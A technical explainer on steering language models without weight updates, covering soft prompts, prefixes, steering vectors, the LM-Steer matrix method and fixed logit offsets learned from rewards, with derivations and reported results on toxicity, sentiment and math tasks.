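# Steering language models with learned vectors and logit offsets instead of weight updates

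## What does it mean to steer a language model without changing its weights?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its output depends on that text and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers who want different behaviour, such as a politer tone or answers in a set format, can train the weights further or write a better prompt. They can also steer the model by training a small set of extra numbers and adding them somewhere in the computation, leaving the weights unchanged. Many authors use "steering" only for changes to a model's internal states, but in a wider sense it also covers trained numbers placed before the input or added to the output scores.

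### One token's path through the model

Most current language models are transformers. This description of them follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of *d* numbers stored in its own row of a large table.

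The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. At each layer a list of *d* numbers, the hidden state, represents the token. The model Gaperon, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both add their results to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

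$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}^{(\ell)} + \text{feedforward}^{(\ell)}$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel between components at different layers and positions. Steering there can work because a vector added to this channel at layer 10 becomes part of the input to every layer above. Modern models also normalise the hidden state before each block, so the size of an added vector matters mainly relative to the size of that state.

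The feed-forward block treats each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. For every token it multiplies the hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The query of token *i* is compared with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the results become weights for averaging the values:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

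Here $d_h$ is the length of a query or key. Another matrix turns the average back into a list of *d* numbers. Because tokens never attend to later ones, the keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in a cache.

After the last layer, the hidden state at the final position is the context vector *c*, a term from Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*. Every token *t* in the vocabulary has an output embedding $e_t$, and the product $c \cdot e_t$ is that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

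$$P(t \mid c) = \frac{\exp(c \cdot e_t)}{\sum_{u} \exp(c \cdot e_u)}$$

Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7. The software picks a token from the resulting probability distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

### Where a trained offset can enter

| Place | Trained numbers | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the input | Soft prompt: a few vectors standing where word embeddings would | Gradients during training; afterwards, an input that accepts vectors as well as tokens |
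| Attention cache | Learned prefix: keys and values for a few imaginary tokens, at every layer | Gradients during training; afterwards, write access to the cache |
| Residual stream | Steering vector: typically one vector of *d* numbers, at one layer | Gradients during training; afterwards, write access to hidden states |
| Logits | Logit offset: one number per vocabulary token | For a fixed offset: sampled outputs, their token probabilities and a score for each; afterwards, a setting that accepts logit biases |

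Gradients are the derivatives of the training loss with respect to the trained numbers. Computing them means running backwards through the whole network, which normally requires a copy of the weights even though the weights never change. That requirement separates the bottom row from the rest. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) consider a company that can reach a model only through a paid interface, and learn one fixed offset from sampled answers alone. OpenAI offers such an interface, documented in *ChatCompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*. Users can send a bias between -100 and 100 for chosen tokens, and the server adds it to the logits before sampling. Some models may not accept the bias, because support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Create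 chat completion* page.

A logit offset can be the same at every step, or it can depend on the text so far, in which case something, often a second model, has to compute it again for each token.

The usual formula for steering the residual stream *h* is $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where the vector *v* gives the direction and the steering factor *α* gives the strength. Developers can apply it at every token or only at some. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds its vector at a few prompt tokens and not at generated ones. The vector then affects the answer mainly by changing the cached keys and values, so the rows of the table overlap more than they appear to.

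The trained methods took their present form in 2021 and 2022. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained prefixes for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to turn data tables into sentences. The prefixes had about 0.1% as many trained numbers as the model has weights, and they came close to matching full fine-tuning. Prefixes for BART, another pretrained model, fell slightly behind fine-tuning on news summaries. A few months later Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, kept only the vectors at the input. On eight language-understanding tasks, their soft prompts did worse than fine-tuning in small versions of Google's T5 but matched it at 11 billion parameters. Work on single vectors inside the network began with the narrower question of whether one vector could make a model reproduce a given sentence. Li and Liang cite a 2020 experiment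 that tested this on an older type of network, and Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, extended it to transformers.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and prompting

Fine-tuning continues training on new data and changes the weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes fine-tuning as replacing a weight matrix *W* with $W + \delta W$, and steering as replacing a hidden state *h* with $h + \delta h$. The change to *h* can be a constant vector or can depend on *h*. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) makes the change depend on *h* by training a small low-rank function that edits hidden states.

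Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. In *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) write its update as $\delta W = W^{\text{down}} W^{\text{up}}$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

In prompting, the user writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model adapts to this context without any direct change to its weights or hidden states. Researchers call this in-context learning. A soft prompt is also part of the model's input, but its vectors need not match any real word.

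The distinction between steering and fine-tuning depends partly on how a change is described. Many network layers compute $Wh + b$, where the bias $b$ is a trained weight. Adding a steering vector to this output is the same as changing $b$, so *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats steering as a special case of a parameter update.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, approach the border from the other side. They argue that steering, long a tool for studying how models work, belongs among the methods of model adaptation, which they define as "any systematic method that reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements". On that definition the mechanism is secondary. They propose eight criteria and rate each method from the published literature: a plus for a strength that studies commonly show, a minus for a known limitation or cost, a zero for mixed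 or thin evidence. These are the ratings in their appendix:

| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA and soft prompts | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable results on similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation to unseen settings | 0 | + | + | + |
| Specificity: little effect on other abilities | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | 0 |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | 0 |
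| Composability: several adaptations at once | + | − | + | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + |

The criteria are more useful than the scores. Ostermann and colleagues call their assessments indicative, and some are hard to reconcile with one another. For example, LoRA gets a plus for compute and trained steering gets a zero, although they describe the two in the appendix as needing comparable resources to train. Nearly all the evidence in the last column comes from one 2024 paper on ReFT, whose edits depend on the hidden state, so the ratings do not necessarily apply to a constant vector. The assessments do not cover logit offsets.

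Part of their case for steering is that it can work without computing gradients. Adding a vector when the model is used never requires gradients, but training the vector beforehand does.

### Trained and extracted vectors

An untrained steering vector comes from comparing a model's hidden states on contrasting texts. The simplest recipe, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises under the name activation addition, runs two prompts through the model and subtracts one hidden state from the other. The more common recipe averages over many pairs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives it as

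$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the hidden state for a response that shows the behaviour and $a_i^{-}$ the one for a response that does not. A vector obtained in this way is an extracted vector. A third source is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break hidden states into many simpler features, from which a researcher picks a direction.

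A trained vector starts as random numbers. The developer adds it to the model's hidden states, measures the probability the model now assigns to the desired text, and uses gradients to adjust the vector, but not the weights, until that probability stops rising.

Extraction finds how hidden states differ between two sets of texts, without testing whether adding that difference will change the output as intended. Training instead selects the vector for its effect on the output. Bao and colleagues report that trained vectors are more effective. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that they also require more complicated training, have more settings to tune and give less insight into what the vector represents.

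The terms used in the literature don't reliably distinguish extracted vectors from trained ones. Subramani and colleagues describe "extracting" vectors, but they find them by gradient descent, so the vectors are trained.

### What a method could reach and what training finds

A steering method can fall short because of its expressiveness or its trainability. Expressiveness is the set of output distributions the method could produce across all possible settings of its numbers. Trainability is whether optimisation finds a good setting in practice.

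In developing prefix-tuning, Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. They instead had a large helper network generate the prefix from a smaller matrix, and trained the two together. Afterward they kept only the prefix and discarded the network and the matrix. Direct training could in principle have found the same prefix, so the helper network made a good prefix easier to find but did not expand what a prefix can express.

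Bao and colleagues train a steering vector's direction *v* and its scaling factor *α* together, whereas earlier work trained only *v* and fixed *α* in advance. Since *αv* is itself a vector, training *α* as well makes no new outputs possible. It does change how training behaves, and their analysis of very wide networks implies that the faster one of the two learns, the slower the other must. For soft prompts, such training difficulties shrank as models grew. Lester and colleagues found that the method of choosing starting values made a large difference in small models and none at 11 billion parameters.

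A failed training run is therefore weak evidence of a real limit, and a mathematical argument is stronger evidence. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) considers adding a separate trained vector to the context vector at each position in the answer, and notes that even this cannot in general reach the ideal distribution for a given reward. One reason is that, in the logit formula, a vector of a few thousand numbers moves all the logits of a much larger vocabulary together, so it cannot set each one freely. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under stated assumptions, there are small datasets that no soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer reproduce.

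Subramani and colleagues experimented with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. They took sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, and for each sentence they trained one vector to make the frozen model produce it from only a start marker. They scored the results with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 100 is a perfect match.

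| Where the vector entered | At every step | At the first step only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 34.0 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward block | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Just before the output embeddings | 6.7 | – |

Training worked reliably in the middle layers. For each of 64 sentences from books, the researchers trained eight vectors from different random starting values, and for 63 of the sentences all eight vectors reproduced the text perfectly. The vectors also captured some meaning. Subramani and colleagues subtracted the average vector of 100 negative restaurant reviews from the average vector of 100 positive ones, then added the difference to the vector of a new sentence. When they added it with enough strength, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Turning positive sentences negative worked less well, and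 one output kept repeating the word "bitter". Reproducing one known sentence is a narrower task than changing how a model answers questions it has never seen, and the model was tiny by present standards.

The score of 6.7 surprised Subramani and colleagues, who suggested that the model has too little capacity left above that point. Algebra makes the suggestion more exact. If *u* is the added vector, each logit becomes

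$$(c + u)\cdot e_t = c \cdot e_t + u \cdot e_t$$

and the extra term $u \cdot e_t$ does not depend on the text so far. The vector favours the same tokens at every step, whichever word ought to come next. Han and colleagues draw the same connection: adding a learned vector to the context vector has much the same effect as a fixed logit offset.

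## Which changes in output can one fixed logit offset express?

Adding a vector *w* to the context vector gives each token *t* a fixed logit offset, $\delta_t = w \cdot e_t$, which multiplies the token's probability by a constant:

$$P'(t \mid c) = \frac{e^{\delta_t}\, P(t \mid c)}{\sum_u e^{\delta_u}\, P(u \mid c)}$$

The denominator rescales the products so that they sum to 1. It varies with the context, but it cancels out of the ratio between two tokens:

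$$\frac{P'(a \mid c)}{P'(b \mid c)} = e^{\delta_a - \delta_b}\; \frac{P(a \mid c)}{P(b \mid c)}$$

The odds of *a* against *b* therefore change by the same factor in every context, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. An offset of 2.2 multiplies a token's odds by about 9. If only one other token is possible, the token's probability rises from 1% to 8%, from 50% to 90%, or from 99% to 99.9%.

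A fixed offset can reach a target distribution only if the ideal correction to the base model's logits is the same in every context, apart from a constant added to all tokens, which the softmax cancels. Cohen and colleagues, who learn offsets from rewards, state this condition and point out that a fixed offset cannot supply the right theorem or the right value in a calculation. A preference for British over American spelling comes close to meeting the condition, but a rule such as "answer in the language of the question" does not, because the words to favour change with the question.

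Increasing the strength of the offset does not simply make every favoured token more likely. If the developer adds *αw* instead of *w*, the probability of token *t* changes with *α* as follows:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log P_\alpha(t \mid c) = \delta_t - \sum_u P_\alpha(u \mid c)\, \delta_u$$

The sum is the average offset, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability as *α* increases while its own offset is above this average, and loses probability once the average exceeds its offset. The average rises with *α* because probability moves towards the tokens with the largest offsets, and eventually only those tokens still gain. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in a simplified model whose steered logits have this form. They observed the same pattern in real language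 models, using extracted vectors.

In practice, a fixed logit offset is useful only within a limited range of strengths. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) reports that, on Llama 3.1 8B, adding 1.0 to the logits of favoured tokens had little effect. Adding 2.0 or 2.5 made the text less fluent and its style harder to recognise, even though the bonus applied only to tokens already among the most likely.

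### Fewer dimensions than tokens

The offsets that *w* can produce span at most *d* dimensions, far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In the largest configuration that Godey and Artzi (2026) tested in *Lost in Backpropagation*, *d* is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. A developer who can edit the logits directly can choose each of the 49,152 offsets separately. Han and colleagues call such a freely learned list a soft word blacklist. They describe an added context vector as equivalent to it, but the equivalence holds in only one direction, because every *w* gives a list of offsets but no *w* can produce most of the possible lists.

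Under this restriction, tokens with similar embeddings get similar offsets. The offsets of two tokens can differ by at most the length of *w* times the distance between their embeddings, so it is hard to separate near-synonyms with a vector. This could also be useful, because a vector trained to suppress some insults will probably suppress others that were missing from the training texts.

The model's own logits are subject to the same limit, called the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if the true log-probabilities vary in too many independent ways across contexts, a model with a small hidden state must get at least one context wrong. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports that anyone who collects about *d* full outputs can work out the subspace that contains all the others, without access to the weights.

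However, the bottleneck matters less for choosing a single next token than these results suggest. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. This is possible because the token embeddings can be spaced around a circle. A context vector that points at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the vector raises the token's probability towards 1. Trained embeddings need not be so well placed, but *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) found that tokens which can never be the most likely are rare. A strong enough *w* can therefore make almost any token dominate, but it cannot also set the odds among all the remaining tokens.

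### The final normalisation

So far *w* has entered directly before the output embeddings. Most current models normalise the last hidden state *h* first, and a developer may add *w* before that step. A common version divides *h* by its root mean square, *r(h)*, and multiplies each coordinate by a trained scale. If $\tilde e_t$ is the output embedding with those scales folded in, the new logit is

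$$\text{logit}'_t = \frac{r(h)}{r(h+w)}\,\text{logit}_t + \frac{w \cdot \tilde e_t}{r(h+w)}$$

Both fractions depend on *h*, so the effect varies with the context. The first fraction scales all the original logits, much as a change in sampling temperature would. The second scales the offsets without changing their relative sizes across tokens. If *w* is short compared with *h*, and *h* has a similar length in most contexts, the result stays close to a fixed offset.

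Without normalisation, the logit offsets grow without bound as steering gets stronger, and the probability concentrates on the tokens with the largest offsets. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that with normalisation, very strong steering makes the logits settle at values that depend on the direction of the vector and no longer on the prompt.

A vector added at an earlier layer still passes through attention and feed-forward blocks, so its effect on the logits can depend much more on the context.

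### A change that no fixed offset can make

Consider a language with two tokens, A and B. After either token, the base model gives A and B a probability of 50% each. A developer wants B to follow A 90% of the time and A to follow B 90% of the time.

| Previous token | Base probability of B | Target probability of B | Needed shift in log-odds of B | Result of a fixed shift of +2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
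| A | 50% | 90% | +2.2 | 90% |
| B | 50% | 10% | −2.2 | 90% |

A fixed offset produces a shift of $\delta_B - \delta_A$, which is the same in both rows. Any offset that helps after A therefore hurts equally after B. If the training texts contain both contexts equally often, the best fixed offset is zero, and training leaves the model unchanged. Adding the vector before the normalisation does not help either, because the original logits are equal, so rescaling keeps them equal, and the offset has the same sign in both contexts.

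A matrix can make the change. Let the model have two-dimensional vectors:

- The embeddings are $e_A = (0, 0)$ and $e_B = (0, 1)$.
- The context vector is $(1, 0)$ after A and $(-1, 0)$ after B.

All four products $c \cdot e$ are zero, which gives the 50% probabilities. Now replace each embedding *e* with $e + We$, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W e_A = (0, 0), \qquad W e_B = (2.2, 0)$$

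B's logit becomes +2.2 after A and −2.2 after B, while A's stays at zero, which meets both targets. The first coordinate of the context vector already differed between the two contexts, but it had no effect on the output because both embeddings had a zero there. The matrix makes B's logit depend on that coordinate.

### LM-Steer

Han and colleagues apply the same operation to trained models under the name LM-Steer. They replace every output embedding *e* with $(I + \varepsilon W)e$, where *I* is the identity matrix, *W* is a trained matrix of *d* × *d* numbers and *ε* sets the strength. The logit becomes

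$$c \cdot (I + \varepsilon W)\, e_t = c \cdot e_t + \varepsilon\, c \cdot W e_t$$

and the second term is a logit offset that depends on the context through *c*.

Adding a multiple of $W^\top c$ to the context vector gives the same logits as changing the embeddings. Han and colleagues' code does it this way, which is faster and avoids problems in models that use one table for input and output embeddings. LM-Steer thus adds a linear function of the context vector, whereas the plain vector *w* is the same in every context.

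Han and colleagues train *W* on texts with style labels, with *ε* fixed at 0.001. They maximise the probability of positive texts under *W* and, where they have negative texts, of those texts under −*W*. Both groups also differ from the model's original training data in ways unrelated to the style. A second matrix, added with the same sign for both groups, captures that shared difference. Training takes 1,000 steps on one GPU. For GPT-2 Large, whose hidden states have 1,280 numbers, *W* contains about 1.6 million numbers, or 0.2% of the model's size.

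The user chooses *ε* after training. A larger value strengthens the style, and a negative value steers towards its opposite. Users can also add the matrices for two styles. Han and colleagues transferred a matrix from GPT-2 Large to other models by fitting a linear map between the models' word embeddings, and the matrix kept part of its effect.

A theorem about hidden Markov models motivates the method. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at random from step to step, and each state emits words with its own probabilities. Han and colleagues describe each state by a semantic part and a condition part, which stands for something like style. The theorem states that if two sources of text have starting points that differ only in the condition part, a single matrix applied to the word embeddings can turn a language model of the first source into one of the second.

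This result needs strong assumptions. The language model must match the hidden Markov model exactly, and the products $c \cdot e$ must be the probabilities themselves, with no softmax. The coordinates that describe the states must also be independent of one another in several ways. Han and colleagues searched numerically for a model with 200 states that satisfies these constraints, and all four attempts came very close. The search shows that the assumptions are compatible with one another, but it gives no evidence that English text or GPT-2 satisfies them.

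### Can a matrix express any shift?

Han and colleagues also claim that LM-Steer can express any distribution shift. More precisely, for any two distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over texts of limited length, they construct a model and a matrix such that steering the model with the matrix produces $D_2$ and steering it with the negative of the matrix produces $D_1$.

The construction reserves one coordinate for every combination of a prefix and a next token. The context vector has a 1 in each coordinate that belongs to the current prefix, and zeros elsewhere. For each prefix, the embedding of a token contains the average of the token's two target probabilities, $(D_1 + D_2)/2$. *W* is diagonal, with the entries $(D_2 - D_1)/(D_1 + D_2)$. With *ε* set to 1, the steered product is

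$$c \cdot (I + W)\, e = \frac{D_1 + D_2}{2}\left(1 + \frac{D_2 - D_1}{D_1 + D_2}\right) = D_2$$

and the same calculation with −*W* gives $D_1$.

The algebra is correct, but it applies to a model built for the proof. Someone steering GPT-2 has to use its existing context vectors and embeddings. The construction also would not fit into GPT-2, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, even two-token texts require about 2.5 billion coordinates, while GPT-2 Large has only 1,280. The proof again treats $c \cdot e$ as a probability, but this is easier to fix. If all probabilities are positive, the construction can use log-probabilities throughout, and a softmax then returns the right values.

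A small change to the two-token example shows how a matrix can fail in a given model. If the embeddings stay the same but the context vector is (1, 0) after A and (2, 0) after B, the base model still gives 50% everywhere. But the offset is linear in *c*, so for any *W* the offset after B is twice the offset after A. It therefore cannot be +2.2 in one context and −2.2 in the other. In a real model with *d*-dimensional states, the offsets in *d* contexts with linearly independent state vectors determine the offsets in all the rest.

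The proof shows that a matrix can produce any shift between two such distributions if the developer may choose the model freely. Even then, a fixed offset multiplies the odds by the same factors in every context, however well the developer designs the context vectors and embeddings.

The paper's argument against fixed offsets is weaker than its conclusion. Han and colleagues take $D_1$ to be a distribution that always produces "AB", and $D_2$ to be one that produces "AB" and "BA" equally often. Under $D_1$, a text never starts with B, and no finite offset can raise a probability of zero. But a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, as Cohen and colleagues note. Suppose a model starts with A 99.9% of the time, follows A with B 99.9% of the time, and follows B with A 99.9999% of the time. It almost always produces "AB". Adding 6.9 to B's logit makes A and B about equally likely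 as the first token, and each is still followed by the other at least 99.9% of the time. So a fixed offset can turn a close approximation of $D_1$ into a close approximation of $D_2$. This objection doesn't apply to the alternating example above, because all its probabilities are well above zero.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Han and colleagues compared LM-Steer with a soft word blacklist in two tests on GPT-2, a model from 2019. For the first test, detoxification, they trained on online comments with toxicity labels, then gave the steered model 10,000 harmless prompts from a public collection and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. "Toxicity probability" in the table is the estimated chance of a score above 0.5. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for GPT-2 Large to predict,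 and lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

| Method | Average of the highest toxicity per prompt | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| GPT-2 Large with LM-Steer | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.3 |
| GPT-2 Large with a fixed offset | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 Large with LoRA | 0.365 | 0.210 | 21.1 |

LM-Steer produced the least toxic text of the three steered versions, but also the least predictable. Some of its lead over the fixed offset may come from stronger steering. On a separate set of prompts, Han and colleagues raised *ε* from 0.001 to 0.008, and the toxicity probability fell from 0.560 to 0.118 while perplexity rose from 24.2 to 31.3. They don't report how toxicity and perplexity change with the strength of the fixed offset, so it is unclear which method would produce less toxic text at equal perplexity.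 Perplexity is also an imperfect guide here, because the model that judged the text also wrote it, and repetitive text can score well. The fixed offset's continuations were slightly less varied than LM-Steer's.

The fixed offset, with one number per token, did better on toxicity than LoRA, which trained 18 million numbers. LoRA can reach a larger set of output distributions, but that evidently did not guarantee a better result. Toxicity also suits a fixed offset, since much of it probably depends on individual words. When Han and colleagues decomposed their trained matrix, several of the strongest directions matched words such as "stupid", "idiot" and "loser".

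Han and colleagues also tried training the word embeddings directly, which allows more changes than a single matrix does. The toxicity probability was 0.095, the average of the highest toxicity scores was 0.289, and the perplexity was 20.4. They call this inferior to LM-Steer, and the average of the highest toxicity scores was worse. But the difference in toxicity probability is smaller than the variation between LM-Steer's training runs, and the perplexity is clearly better.

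Human judgements were less decisive than the automatic scores. Four students compared 50 texts from LM-Steer with texts from each of three alternatives. They rated LM-Steer less toxic than LoRA in 19.0% of comparisons, more toxic in 11.5%, and tied in the rest. The alternatives did not include the fixed offset.

In the second test, on sentiment, Han and colleagues trained on film reviews and counted the continuations that an automatic classifier rated as positive. The results below are again for GPT-2 Large, except in the unsteered column.

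| Goal and prompts | Unsteered | LM-Steer | Fixed offset | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More positive: neutral prompts | 50.0% | 90.7% | 86.4% | 26.9% |
| More positive: negative prompts | 0.0% | 41.2% | 25.6% | 7.2% |
| More positive: perplexity | 29.3 | 41.2 | 99.5 | 158.6 |
| More negative: neutral prompts | 50.0% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 20.1% |
| More negative: positive prompts | 99.1% | 54.8% | 73.7% | 57.7% |
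| More negative: perplexity | 29.3 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 192.1 |

These results are better evidence for the matrix. The fixed offset came close to LM-Steer on neutral prompts but fell well behind when the prompt opposed the target sentiment. Its text was also much harder to predict when steered toward positive sentiment. The LoRA figures deserve little weight because the training probably went wrong. Training for positive sentiment left the model less positive on neutral prompts than the unsteered model.

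DExperts, an older method that computes a context-dependent logit offset using additional trained models, was a stronger competitor. Its large version made 94.5% of the continuations of neutral prompts positive. When steering continuations of positive prompts towards negative sentiment, it left only 36.0% positive, compared with 54.8% for LM-Steer.

### Later tests on newer models

*EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested LM-Steer on two newer models, with 2,000 training texts for each task, and compared it with an extracted vector added at a middle-to-late layer. The safety score is the share of continuations with a toxicity below 0.5, and the sentiment score is the share that a classifier rates as positive.

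| Method | Safety, Gemma-2-9B | Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | Sentiment, Gemma-2-9B | Sentiment, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 55.5% |
| LM-Steer | 63.8% | 73.5% | 60.4% | 59.4% |
| Extracted vector | 64.7% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 66.3% |

LM-Steer had the best safety score on Qwen, but it barely changed sentiment on either model. It also reduced an automatic fluency score from 5.0 to 3.3 on Qwen's sentiment task. Xu and colleagues point to the method's sensitivity to its settings and its need for labelled data. The large sentiment effects on GPT-2 did not carry over to these models, at least with the settings Xu and colleagues chose.

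Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, asking Qwen3-8B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as answering in Spanish and using 10 to 50 words. With LM-Steer, the model met both constraints in 18.1% of answers on one set of combinations and 13.4% on a more difficult set. With written instructions, it met both in 90.7% and 71.8%. Another language model rated answer quality from 1 to 5, and the LM-Steer answers averaged 1.3.

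The low score may partly reflect interference between separately trained matrices, which would not occur in a test of one constraint at a time. But Radevski and colleagues also consider LM-Steer a poor fit for the task because it suits soft preferences such as sentiment rather than exact rules. A word limit, for example, requires the logit of the end-of-text token to rise after a certain number of words. A fixed offset cannot do this, and a matrix can do it only if the context vector already encodes the word count in a form that a linear function can use.

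## How are logit offsets learned when only a model's outputs are visible?

Training LM-Steer requires the model's context vectors, which companies that sell access to a model do not normally reveal. Cohen and colleagues calculate a fixed offset from sampled answers, their token probabilities and their scores, without context vectors or gradient descent.

### The ideal correction

Suppose a program gives every finished answer *y* a reward *r(y)*, such as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Maximising the reward alone could push the model far from its normal text, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away:

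$$\max_q \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \tau\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and *q* is the new distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*q*/$p_0$) over answers drawn from *q*. The temperature *τ* sets the strength of the penalty. This objective is standard in reinforcement learning for language models, and its solution has a simple form:

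$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

With *τ* = 1, every correct answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to every wrong one. If the base model solves a problem 30% of the time, the ideal distribution gives a correct answer 54% of the time.

A language model generates one token at a time, so the formula has to be turned into next-token probabilities. Let *s* be the prompt plus the text so far. Let *Z(s, t)* be the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over all the ways in which the base model might finish the answer after adding token *t*. Then

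$$P^*(t \mid s) \propto P_0(t \mid s)\, Z(s,t), \qquad \text{logit}^*_t = \text{logit}_t + \log Z(s,t)$$

The ideal logit offset is therefore log *Z(s, t)*. It is larger for tokens from which the base model tends to reach a high reward. Computing it exactly would require trying many completions for every candidate token at every step.

For their accuracy experiments, Cohen and colleagues use a more extreme reward, 0 for a correct answer and −∞ for a wrong one. The factor $e^{r/\tau}$ is then 1 or 0 for any *τ*, and *Z(s, t)* is the probability that the base model answers correctly after choosing *t*. If it answers correctly 40% of the time after "So" and 20% after "Perhaps", the ideal correction raises the logit of "So" by log 2, about 0.69, relative to "Perhaps".

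For one fixed vector *δ* to be ideal, that ratio would have to be 2 to 1 in every context, and every other pair of tokens would need a constant ratio too:

$$\log Z(s,t) = \delta_t + c(s)$$

Here *c(s)* depends on the context but not on the token.

### Estimating the vector from samples

Cohen and colleagues sample answers from the base model, score them, and pick random positions in each answer. At each position they record the token and its probability. They then compute, for every token *t* in the vocabulary,

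$$\hat Z_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{positions where } t \text{ was sampled}} \frac{e^{r/\tau}}{P_0(t \mid s)}$$

where *n* is the total number of recorded positions. Without the division, common tokens would get high values just for being common. With it, a token that had a probability of 0.5 counts twice, and one that had a probability of 0.01 counts 100 times. On average, $\hat Z_t$ then equals the value of $e^{r/\tau}$ that would result from inserting *t* at a random position and letting the base model finish. Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring.

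If the condition above holds exactly, the logarithm of this average is the right offset, up to a constant. Otherwise, the average combines contexts where the token helps and contexts where it makes no sense.

The weighting also makes the estimates for rare tokens noisy, because a single lucky occurrence can count for thousands. Tokens that never occurred have an estimate of zero, whose logarithm is −∞. To deal with both problems, Cohen and colleagues add a small constant *α* before taking the logarithm:

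$$\delta_t = \log(\alpha + \hat Z_t) - \text{average over the vocabulary}$$

A larger *α* pulls all the offsets towards zero. The value of *α* was chosen on held-out problems and ranged from 0.007 to 0.110 in the accuracy experiments.

The experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, used 64 sampled answers per training problem and 128 recorded positions per answer. For several thousand problems, that is hundreds of thousands of answers, which would be expensive to sample through a paid API. But trying a different *τ* or *α* needs no new samples.

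### A guarantee with demanding conditions

Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in average reward:

$$\text{gain} \;\geq\; \frac{V_0}{R}\left(1 - e^{-R/\tau}\right) \;-\; R\,\varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{T}{8}}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and *R*, and answers are *T* tokens long. $V_0$ is the variance of the reward among the base model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The approximation error *ε* is the largest distance between the ideal correction and the fixed vector over all contexts the ideal model could reach.

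With a reward range of 1, a temperature of 1, a variance of 0.21 and answers of 500 tokens, the bound becomes 0.133 − 7.9*ε*, which is positive only if *ε* is below about 0.017. A variance of 0.21 is already generous, since it describes a model that solves every problem 30% of the time. A model that always solves the same 30% of problems has a variance of zero, and reweighting its answers cannot help.

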